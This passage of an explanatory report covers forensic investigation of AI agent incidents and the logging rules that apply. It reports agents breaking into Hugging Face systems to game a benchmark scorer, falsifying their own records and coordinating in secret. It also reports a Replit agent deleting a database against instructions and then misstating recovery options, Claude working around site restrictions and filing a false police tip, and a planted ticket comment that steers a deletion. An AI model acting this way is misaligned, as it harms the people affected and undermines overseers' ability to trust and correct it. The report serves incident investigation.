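
This is useful for choosing which runs to review, but it only detects that a run is unusual and doesn't identify what the agent was trying to do. It could also miss the deletion of vol-A, because a run in which the agent cut the storage bill as Dana asked but deleted one volume too many might look much like a successful one.

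Better tools might find a feature, active at 14:32:04, that people would call "get past the error". As with the ticket comment, its presence wouldn't show that it caused the deletion, because a model can represent something without acting on it. An investigator with access to the model's weights could test this by suppressing the feature, replaying the call 50 times, and counting the deletions again.

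## Forensic examinations and incident reports

A replay requires a saved context and a model that is still available. After a real incident, investigators have to work with whatever records the software happened to keep. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines the data left behind when someone uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and instruct through messaging apps such as Telegram.

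### What OpenClaw leaves on a disk

Gruber and Hilgert first examined OpenClaw's source code to learn where it stores data. They then installed it on a virtual machine and saved a disk image, an exact copy of everything on the disk. They performed one action at a time, such as completing a setup step or sending the agent a request, and saved another image after each. A script compared each image with the previous one and listed the files that had appeared, disappeared, or changed in name, content or timestamp. They filtered out the operating system's background changes, opened the remaining files and checked them against what they had typed.

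| Record | What an examiner can learn | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | Messages, tool calls, results, and any reasoning the provider released | Omits the full prompt |
| Configuration backups | Which model and permissions applied at roughly a given time | Only as exact as the dates of the backups |
| Memory and workspace files | What the agent had stored about its user and its work | May have changed since the incident |
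| History of scheduled tasks | Which actions ran without a new request | Doesn't explain why someone set up the task |
| Runtime logs | When each tool call started and ended, and in some entries which tools the model could use | OpenClaw deletes files older than 24 hours |

The transcript is the most detailed of these records. It links each tool call to its result through an ID. When someone deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the file, so an examiner can still read it. The transcript can also contain more than the user saw, because with some models OpenClaw sends the user only the final answer, not the reasoning or tool calls. A line in the transcript about deleting a disk therefore doesn't prove that the owner knew about the deletion.

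The runtime logs provide a check on the transcript, since a tool call that appears only in the logs may mean that someone altered the transcript. The logs can also contain the list of tools available to the model, which a replay would need. But OpenClaw's 24-hour limit on keeping logs is fixed in its code, and the cleanup runs whenever the logging software starts. The logs might still exist when the colleague asked about vol-A the next morning, but they would probably be gone a week later.

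OpenClaw doesn't store the context it sends to the model, so an examiner has to rebuild it from the transcript, memory files and settings, any of which may have changed since. One field in the session index can list the files OpenClaw inserted into the prompt, but Gruber and Hilgert found that this field doesn't persist reliably, and it may describe only the latest state.

Suppose that when the agent deleted vol-A, its memory file contained the note "unattached disks are safe to delete", and that Dana corrected the note by hand that evening. The next day an examiner would find the corrected version. The transcript includes changes the agent made to its files through its own tools, but not Dana's edit, so neither the file nor the transcript would contain the sentence that may have led to the deletion.

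Gruber and Hilgert also couldn't get OpenClaw to behave identically twice, even when they fixed every setting they controlled. When asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of things to check periodically, so an examiner who found no scheduled task couldn't conclude that nobody had asked for a reminder. Files written by ordinary software, such as settings and credentials, were the same each time.

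Gruber and Hilgert tested one version of one agent on one operating system and examined only the disk, so a different agent may leave more or less evidence. An earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for multi-agent systems, recovered no reasoning traces or structured records of tool calls. According to Gruber and Hilgert, the study didn't treat these as kinds of evidence, and AutoGen had also dropped its runtime logging.

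### Who asked for the action

Gruber and Hilgert propose that examiners who have a timeline then place each action in one of four classes. The table applies these classes to vol-A.

| Class | What the records of vol-A would have to show |
|---|---|
| Directly instructed by the user | Dana wrote "delete vol-A" |
| Interpreted from an ambiguous instruction | Dana asked for lower storage costs, and the agent took that to include vol-A |
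| Initiated by the agent | The agent deleted vol-A for a purpose that Dana's request didn't cover |
| Indeterminate | The surviving records fit more than one of these |

The classes work well for separating "delete vol-A" from everything else, because an examiner can check whether the transcript contains those words. Telling interpretation from initiative is much harder, since it depends on why the agent acted. A deletion to save money is an interpretation of Dana's request. A deletion to clear an error could be either, depending on whether the failing command was a sensible part of cutting costs. Gruber and Hilgert don't report whether two examiners would classify the same action the same way.

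The ticket comment doesn't fit any of the four classes well, because someone other than the user instructed the agent to delete vol-A. The US agencies' definition of an uninstructed action at least excludes orders from an attacker, but an examiner with only these classes would have to apply one of them loosely or write "indeterminate".

The transcript can also mislead an examiner about who the user was. OpenClaw's main agent can start a subagent and give it a task, which the subagent's transcript labels as a message from a user. An examiner who read only this transcript might conclude that a person had ordered the deletion. The examiner can correct the mistake by checking the main agent's transcript or the field in the session index that names the subagent's parent.

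### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies had records of the events, and outside investigators later read the agents' reasoning. This makes it possible to compare what each kind of record revealed about the agents' motive.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards turned off to measure what its models could do.

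Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone had connected the intrusion to OpenAI. The company used language models to build a timeline from a log of more than 17,000 events, identify the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model was behind it, and it gave no motive.

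A fuller timeline followed later in July. Hugging Face says it recovered about 17,600 actions that the agent took from 9 to 13 July, an average of almost three a minute, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The actions came from the agent's own logs on a code sandbox, according to another passage, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, so the company was relying partly on records the intruder had left behind.

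By then Hugging Face knew about the test, and it believed the agent had carried out the whole intrusion to cheat by stealing the test's solutions. This was a reasonable inference from where the agent went and what it took, but it was still an inference. The intrusion also turned out to involve several hundred agents rather than one.

### What a dry run reveals

According to Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, every destructive call to the cloud provider used the dry-run setting. This seemed to show restraint. On AWS's EC2, for example, a dry run checks whether the caller has permission for an action without carrying it out. If the agent in Dana's company had sent its `DeleteVolume` request this way, AWS would have reported whether the agent had permission and left vol-A in place.

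The setting shows that those calls destroyed nothing, but the caller could have learned from them what it was allowed to destroy. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do.

An agent might use the setting out of caution. It might also be testing its permissions to prepare for a real deletion later, or copying the setting from engineers' scripts it had seen in training. Or it might only want information and have no reason to delete anything. The log entries would be the same in each case.

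The agents' reasoning provides one clue. One agent noticed that a key it had obtained would let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but decided not to because of the ethical risks. It kept using its stolen credentials for other things. It was one of hundreds of agents, and nothing published connects its decision to the dry-run calls.

### How two companies found that they had the same incident

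OpenAI had the agents' transcripts all along but took a while to realise what was in them. Its technical report on the incident lists several early signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, made some fixes, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

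The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July. When Hugging Face announced the attack three days later, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. A new alert on 19 July prompted the investigation that led OpenAI to its own agents.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. In its investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The stolen credentials served as an unplanned correlation identifier between the two companies' logs.

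This established whose agents they were. Neither company needed to know the agents' purpose to make the match, and the match didn't reveal it.

### What the reasoning and messages added

OpenAI then let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work on its premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with the full, unsummarised reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and roughly 700 of those joined the attack.

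METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser goal. Many had an impossible task because the flaw they were supposed to use could not give them what they needed. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any success achieved another way, so they looked for ways to fool it. They hoped Hugging Face had records of other runs, which might contain clues.

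OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the agents could have passed without accessing Hugging Face. Their false belief explains much of what they did, but an investigator could not have discovered that belief from the 17,600 actions alone.

To count motives, an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged every reason it found.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
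|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring to see what was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tags add up to 367, or three to four reasons per agent. When the model had to pick one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might seek another run's records to learn about the scorer. The investigators also didn't have time to check the tags in detail.

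The agents' earlier behaviour supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on the tags. Between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack, most of the message board activity went into projects for getting past the scorer, and the attack grew out of one of those projects. Some agents risked failing their own task to find out how the scorer worked. Agents that only wanted an answer key would have had little reason to take that risk.

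The evidence has some weaknesses. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long, and about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on that model. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and one of its write-ups didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies but isn't confident it would have noticed them.

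The investigators also couldn't run the model that drove most of the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it afterwards. They could read the agents' stated reasons for attacking, but they couldn't test whether the attack would still happen without the belief about the scorer. METR's conclusion is therefore about the agents' stated reasons, supported by a pattern of behaviour.

### How the attributed motive changed

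| Published in 2026 | Source | Motive given |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face's first disclosure | None |
| 21 July | OpenAI's first statement | To find secret information for cheating the evaluation |
| Late July | Hugging Face's timeline | To steal the test's solutions |
| 26 August | METR | Mainly to understand the scorer |
| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report | To solve the evaluation tasks |

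The accounts agree that the agents' general motive was to get a passing score, but they differ on the specific objective. Hugging Face said the agents were looking for answers, while METR found that most were looking for information about how the test was marked. OpenAI's July wording was broad enough to cover both, although it mentioned solutions among the things the models expected to find. Its August report keeps the broader description and calls the attack a byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Both descriptions can be true, because an agent can pursue a passing score in a way that defeats the purpose of the test.

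The fix depends on why the agents acted. If they were trying to get the answers, moving the answers somewhere safer might prevent a repeat. If they were reacting to impossible tasks and a scorer they had imagined, OpenAI would also need to remove the impossible tasks and tell agents how it scores them.

Accounts of what the agents knew changed even more. In July, Fortune reported that the models may not have considered their work cheating, but the transcripts contain strong evidence that agents often recognised the work as outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some hesitated on ethical grounds. A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

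METR changed its account as it got more data. It started with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later check suggested that these covered only about 30% of the activity in the attack. A search for signs of intrusion would tend to miss agents that were still working on the scorer, the work in which the purpose is easiest to see. On their third visit, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and could trace the large projects from beginning to end for the first time. They also learned on that visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records.

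Even that collection had gaps. In a sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact tool call behind 93. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. If the harness had timestamped each tool call, it would have saved the investigators a lot of work.

### An outage with two explanations

The records of the Hugging Face incident eventually reached outsiders, but those in a dispute over AWS's own systems have not. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service in December 2025 had followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. People familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make the changes, and that it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

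Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said that a misconfigured role had given more access than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It added that the interruption had affected a single service, a tool customers use to view their costs, in one region in mainland China.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A role with too many permissions explains how the deletion was possible, and an agent's decision explains why it was attempted. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but that doesn't mean a person would have. Establishing what the role allowed and why the deletion was attempted would take different records.

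| Question | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Did Kiro or an engineer choose the deletion? | Kiro's trace, joined to the CloudTrail event |
| Did the role allow more than Amazon intended? | The role's permissions at the time, and the earlier decision on what they should be |
| Did anyone request or approve the deletion? | The engineer's instructions and the approval record |
| Why did Kiro choose to delete the environment? | The full context and reasoning, then replays |

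Neither the newspaper nor Amazon published any of these, so each question is, in Zhao's terms, undecidable for the public. The claim "user error, not AI" would be hard to audit even with all of them, because nobody has defined what would count as either. If Kiro was using the engineer's role, the CloudTrail event alone might not be enough to answer even the first question.

An outsider would also have to trust Amazon for every record, unless someone independent examined them on its premises, as METR did at OpenAI.

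### An agent's account of its own deletion

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

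Lemkin tested the agent's claim about restoring the data and found it false, but he had no way to test its claim about panicking. Many people repeated the claim about panic, probably because it sounds like something a person would say after a terrible mistake. A language model would be likely to write it for the same reason, whatever had led to the deletion. The agent was wrong about whether a backup existed, so it isn't a good source on its own state of mind.

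If Lemkin had believed the wrong answer, he might have given up on the data or overwritten what was left, which could have done more harm than the deletion. For the same reason, Dana's colleague should look for a backup of vol-A before asking the agent whether there is one.

Replit responded by separating customers' development databases from their live ones, which would protect a customer's data whatever the agent's reason for acting.

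### A false tip and a two-month delay

Lemkin noticed the deletion at once because the database was his own. When an agent affects somebody else's system, people can take much longer to notice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and work inside the company.

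In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic called the overall impact of the cases minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

After a two-month delay like that, an investigator would find OpenClaw's runtime logs long gone and could search CloudTrail's history of the events for about another month. People who receive an agent's messages are worse off. A police department that gets a false tip, for example, has no transcript and may not know that an AI agent wrote the tip.

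Anthropic says that in most of the cases, Claude ran into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. This behaviour could have several causes. Claude may have been determined to finish its task, but an agent could also work around a restriction because it mistook it for a technical fault, or because it thought the website was part of a test, as the agent in AISI's incident apparently did. These causes call for different fixes. Clearer error messages would help an agent that mistook a restriction for a fault, but not one that understood the restriction and ignored it.

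The false tip has the same problem. Its text shows what Claude submitted, but not whether Claude thought a real detective might read it. Anthropic has the transcripts and could look for signs of this in the reasoning, but someone outside the company can't tell from the tip alone.

### Cases that nobody reports

None of these reports shows how common such cases are. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many agents were in a similar position and behaved well. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, but METR studied only those that used the message board. The 700 that joined the attack were more than half of the 1,200 on the board, but if the total were 20,000, for example, they would be 3.5% of all the agents launched. Neither percentage is a good guide to how ordinary cloud agents behave, since they don't usually work on impossible hacking tasks with their safeguards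 off.

It also isn't known how many agents had an impossible task, never found the message board, and gave up or reported the problem. Their transcripts would be the best comparison for finding out why the others attacked. METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

Published reports also leave out much of what the investigators saw. METR gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed it to publish 30 word for word. To protect OpenAI's intellectual property, METR had to paraphrase other excerpts and OpenAI removed some figures. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't check this, but they have more information than in the Kiro case, where no outsider has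 described the logs.

Most cases that become public involve a visible failure. Suppose the agent deleted vol-A to clear an error, and nobody wanted the data back. The storage bill would go down, Dana would be pleased, and no one would have a reason to open the trace. The agent might clear errors this way for months before it deleted a volume that somebody needed.

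## What rules require, what organisations keep, and what fuller records cost

By then, the traces of the agent's first few deletions might be gone. How long a company keeps them depends on its own policy and, for some AI systems, on the law.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists one group by use, including recruitment, credit checks, education and critical infrastructure. The other group, which includes AI safety components of medical devices and lifts, comes under the product laws in Annex I.

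*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications. They must also help the provider (the system's supplier) monitor it after sale and the deployer (the system's user) monitor its operation. The article lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out for themselves which events are relevant.

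The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Article | Duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can log relevant events automatically | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Same |
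| 26 | The deployer keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Same |
| 86 | The deployer explains certain decisions to the people they affect | Formally 2 August 2026 |

Six months is a minimum, but the period has to suit the system's purpose, and other laws can change it, particularly on data protection. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, but its right to an explanation depends on the high-risk classification, which doesn't apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. The right probably has little practical effect before then.

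Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so companies shouldn't plan for another delay. A system on the market before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Vendors often change the models and tools in their agents, so this exemption could be short, depending on which changes regulators consider significant.

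### When a cloud agent falls outside the Act's duties

Dana's agent is almost certainly not high-risk, because cutting storage costs is not among the uses in Annex III. The nearest category is critical infrastructure, which, according to the law firm Steptoe, covers safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

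The July amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the amendment's introductory text, a system has no safety function if its provider intends it solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. Most cloud operations agents are intended solely for such purposes.

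Some of them could still fall under the second half of the definition. Suppose an electricity company uses an agent to restart and resize the servers that control its grid. The vendor may sell the agent as a convenience, but a bad restart could endanger people. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the European Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. The vendor would need to check them.

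An agent can also become high-risk when its task changes. If Dana's company used the same agent to rank job applicants, the Act's duties could apply to that use even though the model and harness hadn't changed.

### Whether any article requires reasons

None of these four articles requires a record of why the system acted, and Article 12 is about events. The *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), interprets the traceability that Article 12 requires as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An agent sold for managing storage could pass that check whichever explanation of the vol-A call was true.

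Article 86 comes closer, giving people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge the decision. But the deployer can write the explanation after someone asks for it, and Article 86 doesn't require a record of the model's reasons from the time of the decision.

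The right under Article 86 wouldn't help Dana's colleague, who lost some data but wasn't the subject of a decision. It also excludes critical infrastructure, the category in which cloud agents are most likely to be high-risk, so nobody could use it to ask about a decision made by the agent that manages the grid's servers.

The amended Act does require written reasons in one place, the new Article 4a, which lets companies process sensitive personal data to detect bias in AI systems. A company that does this must record why it needed that data and why other data wouldn't do. A person can decide this in advance and write it down, so the requirement is much easier to meet than a similar one for an agent's tool calls would be.

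Some researchers want logs to cover more of what people decide. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI systems share high-risk work. Many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which those logs can miss. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose recording approvals, exceptions and the reasons for them alongside technical events. In one of their scenarios, a bank investigates bad mortgage advice from a chatbot and needs to know which model version and prompt template were live and who had approved them. They say this information is often scattered across a company's code logs, configuration files and email threads.

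For vol-A, such a trail could show who gave the `storage-agent` role permission to delete volumes, and why. This would help explain how the deletion was possible. A person would have given the reason, so an investigator could question them about it.

### Two unfinished standards

CEN's draft, prEN 18229-1, is meant to help providers comply with Article 12. A second, international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers AI logging. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that neither standard was finished. DIN, the German standards body, already lists it as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, which suggests publication this year but doesn't confirm it.

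CEN sent its draft out for comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish the standard in May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties start. The draft is not yet a harmonised standard, so following it doesn't create a legal presumption that a system complies with the Act.

The draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists triggers for log entries, including software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and the outcomes of those requests. For vol-A, these triggers could produce entries for Dana's request and the failed cleanup, but none covers a change in what the agent is trying to do. The draft also warns that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that logging can slow the system down.

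Some definitions in CEN's draft would matter in an investigation. An "event" includes an expected change that doesn't happen, so a provider could log that the agent deleted a volume without the usual backup. "Harm" covers damage to property only when it can lead to injury or interference with fundamental rights. Losing vol-A would probably not qualify unless it contained something like patient records. "Integrity" means both accuracy and completeness, so a provider claiming integrity in this sense would promise more than a hash chain can prove.

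If harm could be irreversible, the draft also requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and work out what caused it. This works better than a fixed six months when harm is discovered slowly, but the provider has to guess how long discovery might take.

### Guidance that includes a rationale

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, part of its Well-Architected guidance, does include a field for the agent's reason. It recommends a fixed format for every agent operation with at least seven fields: timestamp, trace ID, agent ID, session ID, operation type, decision rationale and outcome. An entry for vol-A might look like this:

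| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | 14:32:06 |
| Trace ID | `tr-88` |
| Agent ID | `storage-agent` |
| Session ID | `run-4471` |
| Operation type | delete volume |
| Decision rationale | "vol-A is idle and costs money every month" |
| Outcome | success |

AWS doesn't define what counts as a rationale or who should write it. If the model writes it, the field contains only the stated rationale. Requiring the field could make that rationale less reliable, because the model will produce a reason every time, even when it hadn't written one before. A better name would be `stated_rationale`, with another field for whether the model wrote the text before or after the tool call. The seven fields also don't include the volume's ID, which a company should add.

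The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) came out of a meeting in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including traceable identity, auditability and legibility. The consensus is a non-binding research agenda. Bengio and colleagues note that some of the practices behind the principles are much more mature than others.

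An auditable record of planning could include how the agent split its task into smaller goals and which plans it rejected. In the vol-A run, the agent might have written "snapshot vol-A first" and then dropped the idea because snapshots cost money. That would be more informative than a single reason, because the investigator could check whether the agent made the same trade-off with other volumes. But the record would contain only the alternatives the model wrote down, and if a company required a list of rejected plans, the model might invent some.

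### What organisations say they can trace

Good evidence on how many companies keep such records is hard to find. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026), a blog post from a market research firm, reports that 60% of security leaders lack basic controls for containing agents and that 35% cannot shut down a rogue agent. The post gives no sample size or question wording. IDC's director of content marketing wrote it, and it promotes the company's research on agent governance. Both figures concern stopping an agent, not tracing what it did.

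IDC also mentions a 2026 industry survey in which most organisations said they couldn't verify what their agents do across business systems. More than a third had already deployed agents in finance and accounting. IDC doesn't name the survey's sponsor or say how many organisations made up "most". These numbers suggest that people who work in security are worried about agents, but they aren't enough to estimate how many companies could explain a deletion like vol-A's.

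Better sampling wouldn't solve the whole problem, because respondents may not know what they can trace, and those who have never tried are guessing. Two managers whose companies keep the same records might give different answers, one saying yes because CloudTrail is on and the other saying no because the harness doesn't save full prompts.

A company can learn more by testing its own records. Suppose it picks 50 of its agents' cloud actions at random from the previous month and gives an engineer a day to trace them. The engineer finds the assigned task for 45 of them, the exact tool call for 38 and the model's full input for 12. The company now knows that its records are weakest on the model's input, which a yes-or-no survey question would probably not have revealed. METR made a similar check on a sample of messages from the Hugging Face incident.

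Researchers can also inspect agent software directly, as Dai and colleagues did with 16 frameworks. This doesn't rely on what companies say, but it shows only what the software records, not which settings companies use or how long they keep the records.

### How much storage full context needs

Companies might save less than they could because an agent's prompts are long and the harness sends them repeatedly. Suppose a run has 200 model calls with an average input of 60,000 tokens, and each token takes 4 bytes as text. Saving the full input of every call takes:

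200 × 60,000 × 4 bytes = 48,000,000 bytes = 48 MB

Most of this is text that an earlier call already contained. If the context grows evenly from almost nothing to 120,000 tokens, its average length is 60,000, as above. The harness can save each piece of text once, when it first appears:

120,000 × 4 bytes = 480,000 bytes ≈ 0.5 MB

The saving is a factor of about 100. In general, it is about half the number of calls, so longer runs benefit more.

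A company with 1,000 such runs a day would produce about 17.5 TB of records a year if it kept full copies, or about 175 GB if it kept only additions. At an assumed $0.02 per GB per month, storing that year's records would cost about $350 a month for full copies or $3.50 for additions. The model calls would cost far more. Each run sends the model 12 million input tokens, so even at an assumed $0.50 per million, the 1,000 runs would cost $6,000 a day. A log service that charges per GB received could cost more than plain storage, but the cost of storing text is not by itself a good reason to discard the context.

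If the harness saves additions instead of complete prompts, it must also save the new, shorter context in full after each compaction, and any change to the system instructions or the list of tools. If one addition goes missing, nobody can rebuild the later prompts exactly. The harness can also save a hash of each complete prompt, so that an investigator can check that a rebuilt prompt matches the original. At 32 bytes each, the 200 hashes add only 6.4 KB.

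### The risks of keeping everything

A complete record of the context is a copy of everything the agent read. For Dana's agent, this could include support tickets with customers' names, complaints about colleagues, and passwords that a command printed. AWS lists recording personal data and credentials in reasoning traces as a common mistake in agent logging. It warns that once a log contains personal data, every later use of the log raises a data protection concern.

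The July amendment to the AI Act confirms that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies to personal data that companies process because of the Act. Under the GDPR, people can ask a company to erase data about them. The company can refuse in some cases, for example when it needs the data for a legal claim, but the possibility of wanting to replay a run later is a much weaker justification.

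Erasure is particularly difficult when the company has made its log impossible to change. AWS recommends storing compliance logs with a feature called Object Lock, which in its strictest mode prevents anyone from deleting a file before a set date. If the company stores full prompts in this mode for seven years and a customer asks for erasure in the second year, it can't delete the prompt that contains the customer's name.

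The log can also give employees access to things they couldn't otherwise see. An engineer without permission to read support tickets might still be able to search the agent's traces, where the tickets appear as tool results. The company therefore needs to restrict access to the log's text at least as tightly as access to the most sensitive system the agent can read, and to record who opens it. An outside attacker who reached the log would get material from many systems at once.

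Planted instructions also remain in the recorded text. If a company uses an agent to investigate old runs, that agent may read the malicious ticket comment and follow it. The investigating agent should have no permission to change the cloud account.

### Which safeguards prevent a replay

If a company redacts sensitive text before logging it, as AWS recommends, it has no original to use in a replay. How much this matters depends on what the company removes. The exact characters in a password rarely affect which action a model chooses, so replacing a password with a fake one of the same length will probably make little difference. Removing a name or role can matter more. If a ticket comment began "Maria, our head of storage, says" and the log contains "[NAME], our [ROLE], says", the replay omits Maria's seniority, which may have influenced the model's choice.

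Consistent placeholders cause less damage. If Maria becomes "Person 7" throughout the run, the model's input still shows that the same person wrote two comments. The company can measure the remaining difference in advance by replaying invented runs with and without redaction and comparing how often the agent deletes something.

A log that contains only hashes can't support a replay, because nobody can recover the text from them. Hashing also protects short values less than it seems to. Someone trying to find out which of 500 employees a hashed name belongs to can hash all 500 names and look for the match. Adding a secret key to the calculation stops anyone without the key from doing this.

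A combination can work better than any one of these. The company encrypts the full text with a separate key for each run, stores it under tight access controls, and puts only hashes and IDs in the permanent log. To erase a run, it destroys the key. The hash chain stays intact because it never contained the text. But to erase the data of a customer who appears in 40 runs, the company may have to lose the ability to replay all 40. Its lawyers would also need to decide whether destroying a key counts as erasure.

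| Measure | What remains | Can the company replay the call? |
|---|---|---|
| Redacting passwords | Everything else | Usually a close approximation |
| Redacting names and other details | Text with gaps or placeholders | Only approximately |
| Keeping only hashes | Fingerprints of the text | No, unless someone has a copy of the text |
| Encrypting the full text | Everything, for those with the key | Yes, until someone destroys the key |
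| Deleting the text after a set time | Usually IDs, times and outcomes | Only before the deadline |

The last measure in the table is part of tiered retention, in which a company keeps different records for different lengths of time. AWS suggests 7 to 14 days for debugging logs, 30 to 90 days for operational logs and one to seven years for compliance logs. The operational period would be too short for a high-risk system's logs under the AI Act. But Article 12 doesn't explicitly require a high-risk system to log full prompts, so a company might keep event logs for six months and prompts for only two weeks.

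Suppose Dana's company treats prompts as debugging data, tool calls as operational data and the seven-field entries as compliance data. If the colleague asks about vol-A the next morning, all the records are available. After three weeks, the prompts are gone and the company can no longer replay the deletion. After four months, the tool calls are gone too, and the agent activity log contains only the short entry with "vol-A is idle and costs money every month" as its rationale. The company might keep that entry for seven years without the context needed to check it.

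The company could instead keep the encrypted context for a year whenever a run deletes something or changes permissions, and delete most of the rest after 30 days. It should also keep a random sample of ordinary runs, because an investigator who sees only runs with deletions can't tell how often the agent encountered a similar error and left the volume alone. Even then, the company can replay a run only while the provider still offers the same model, which may be less than a year.
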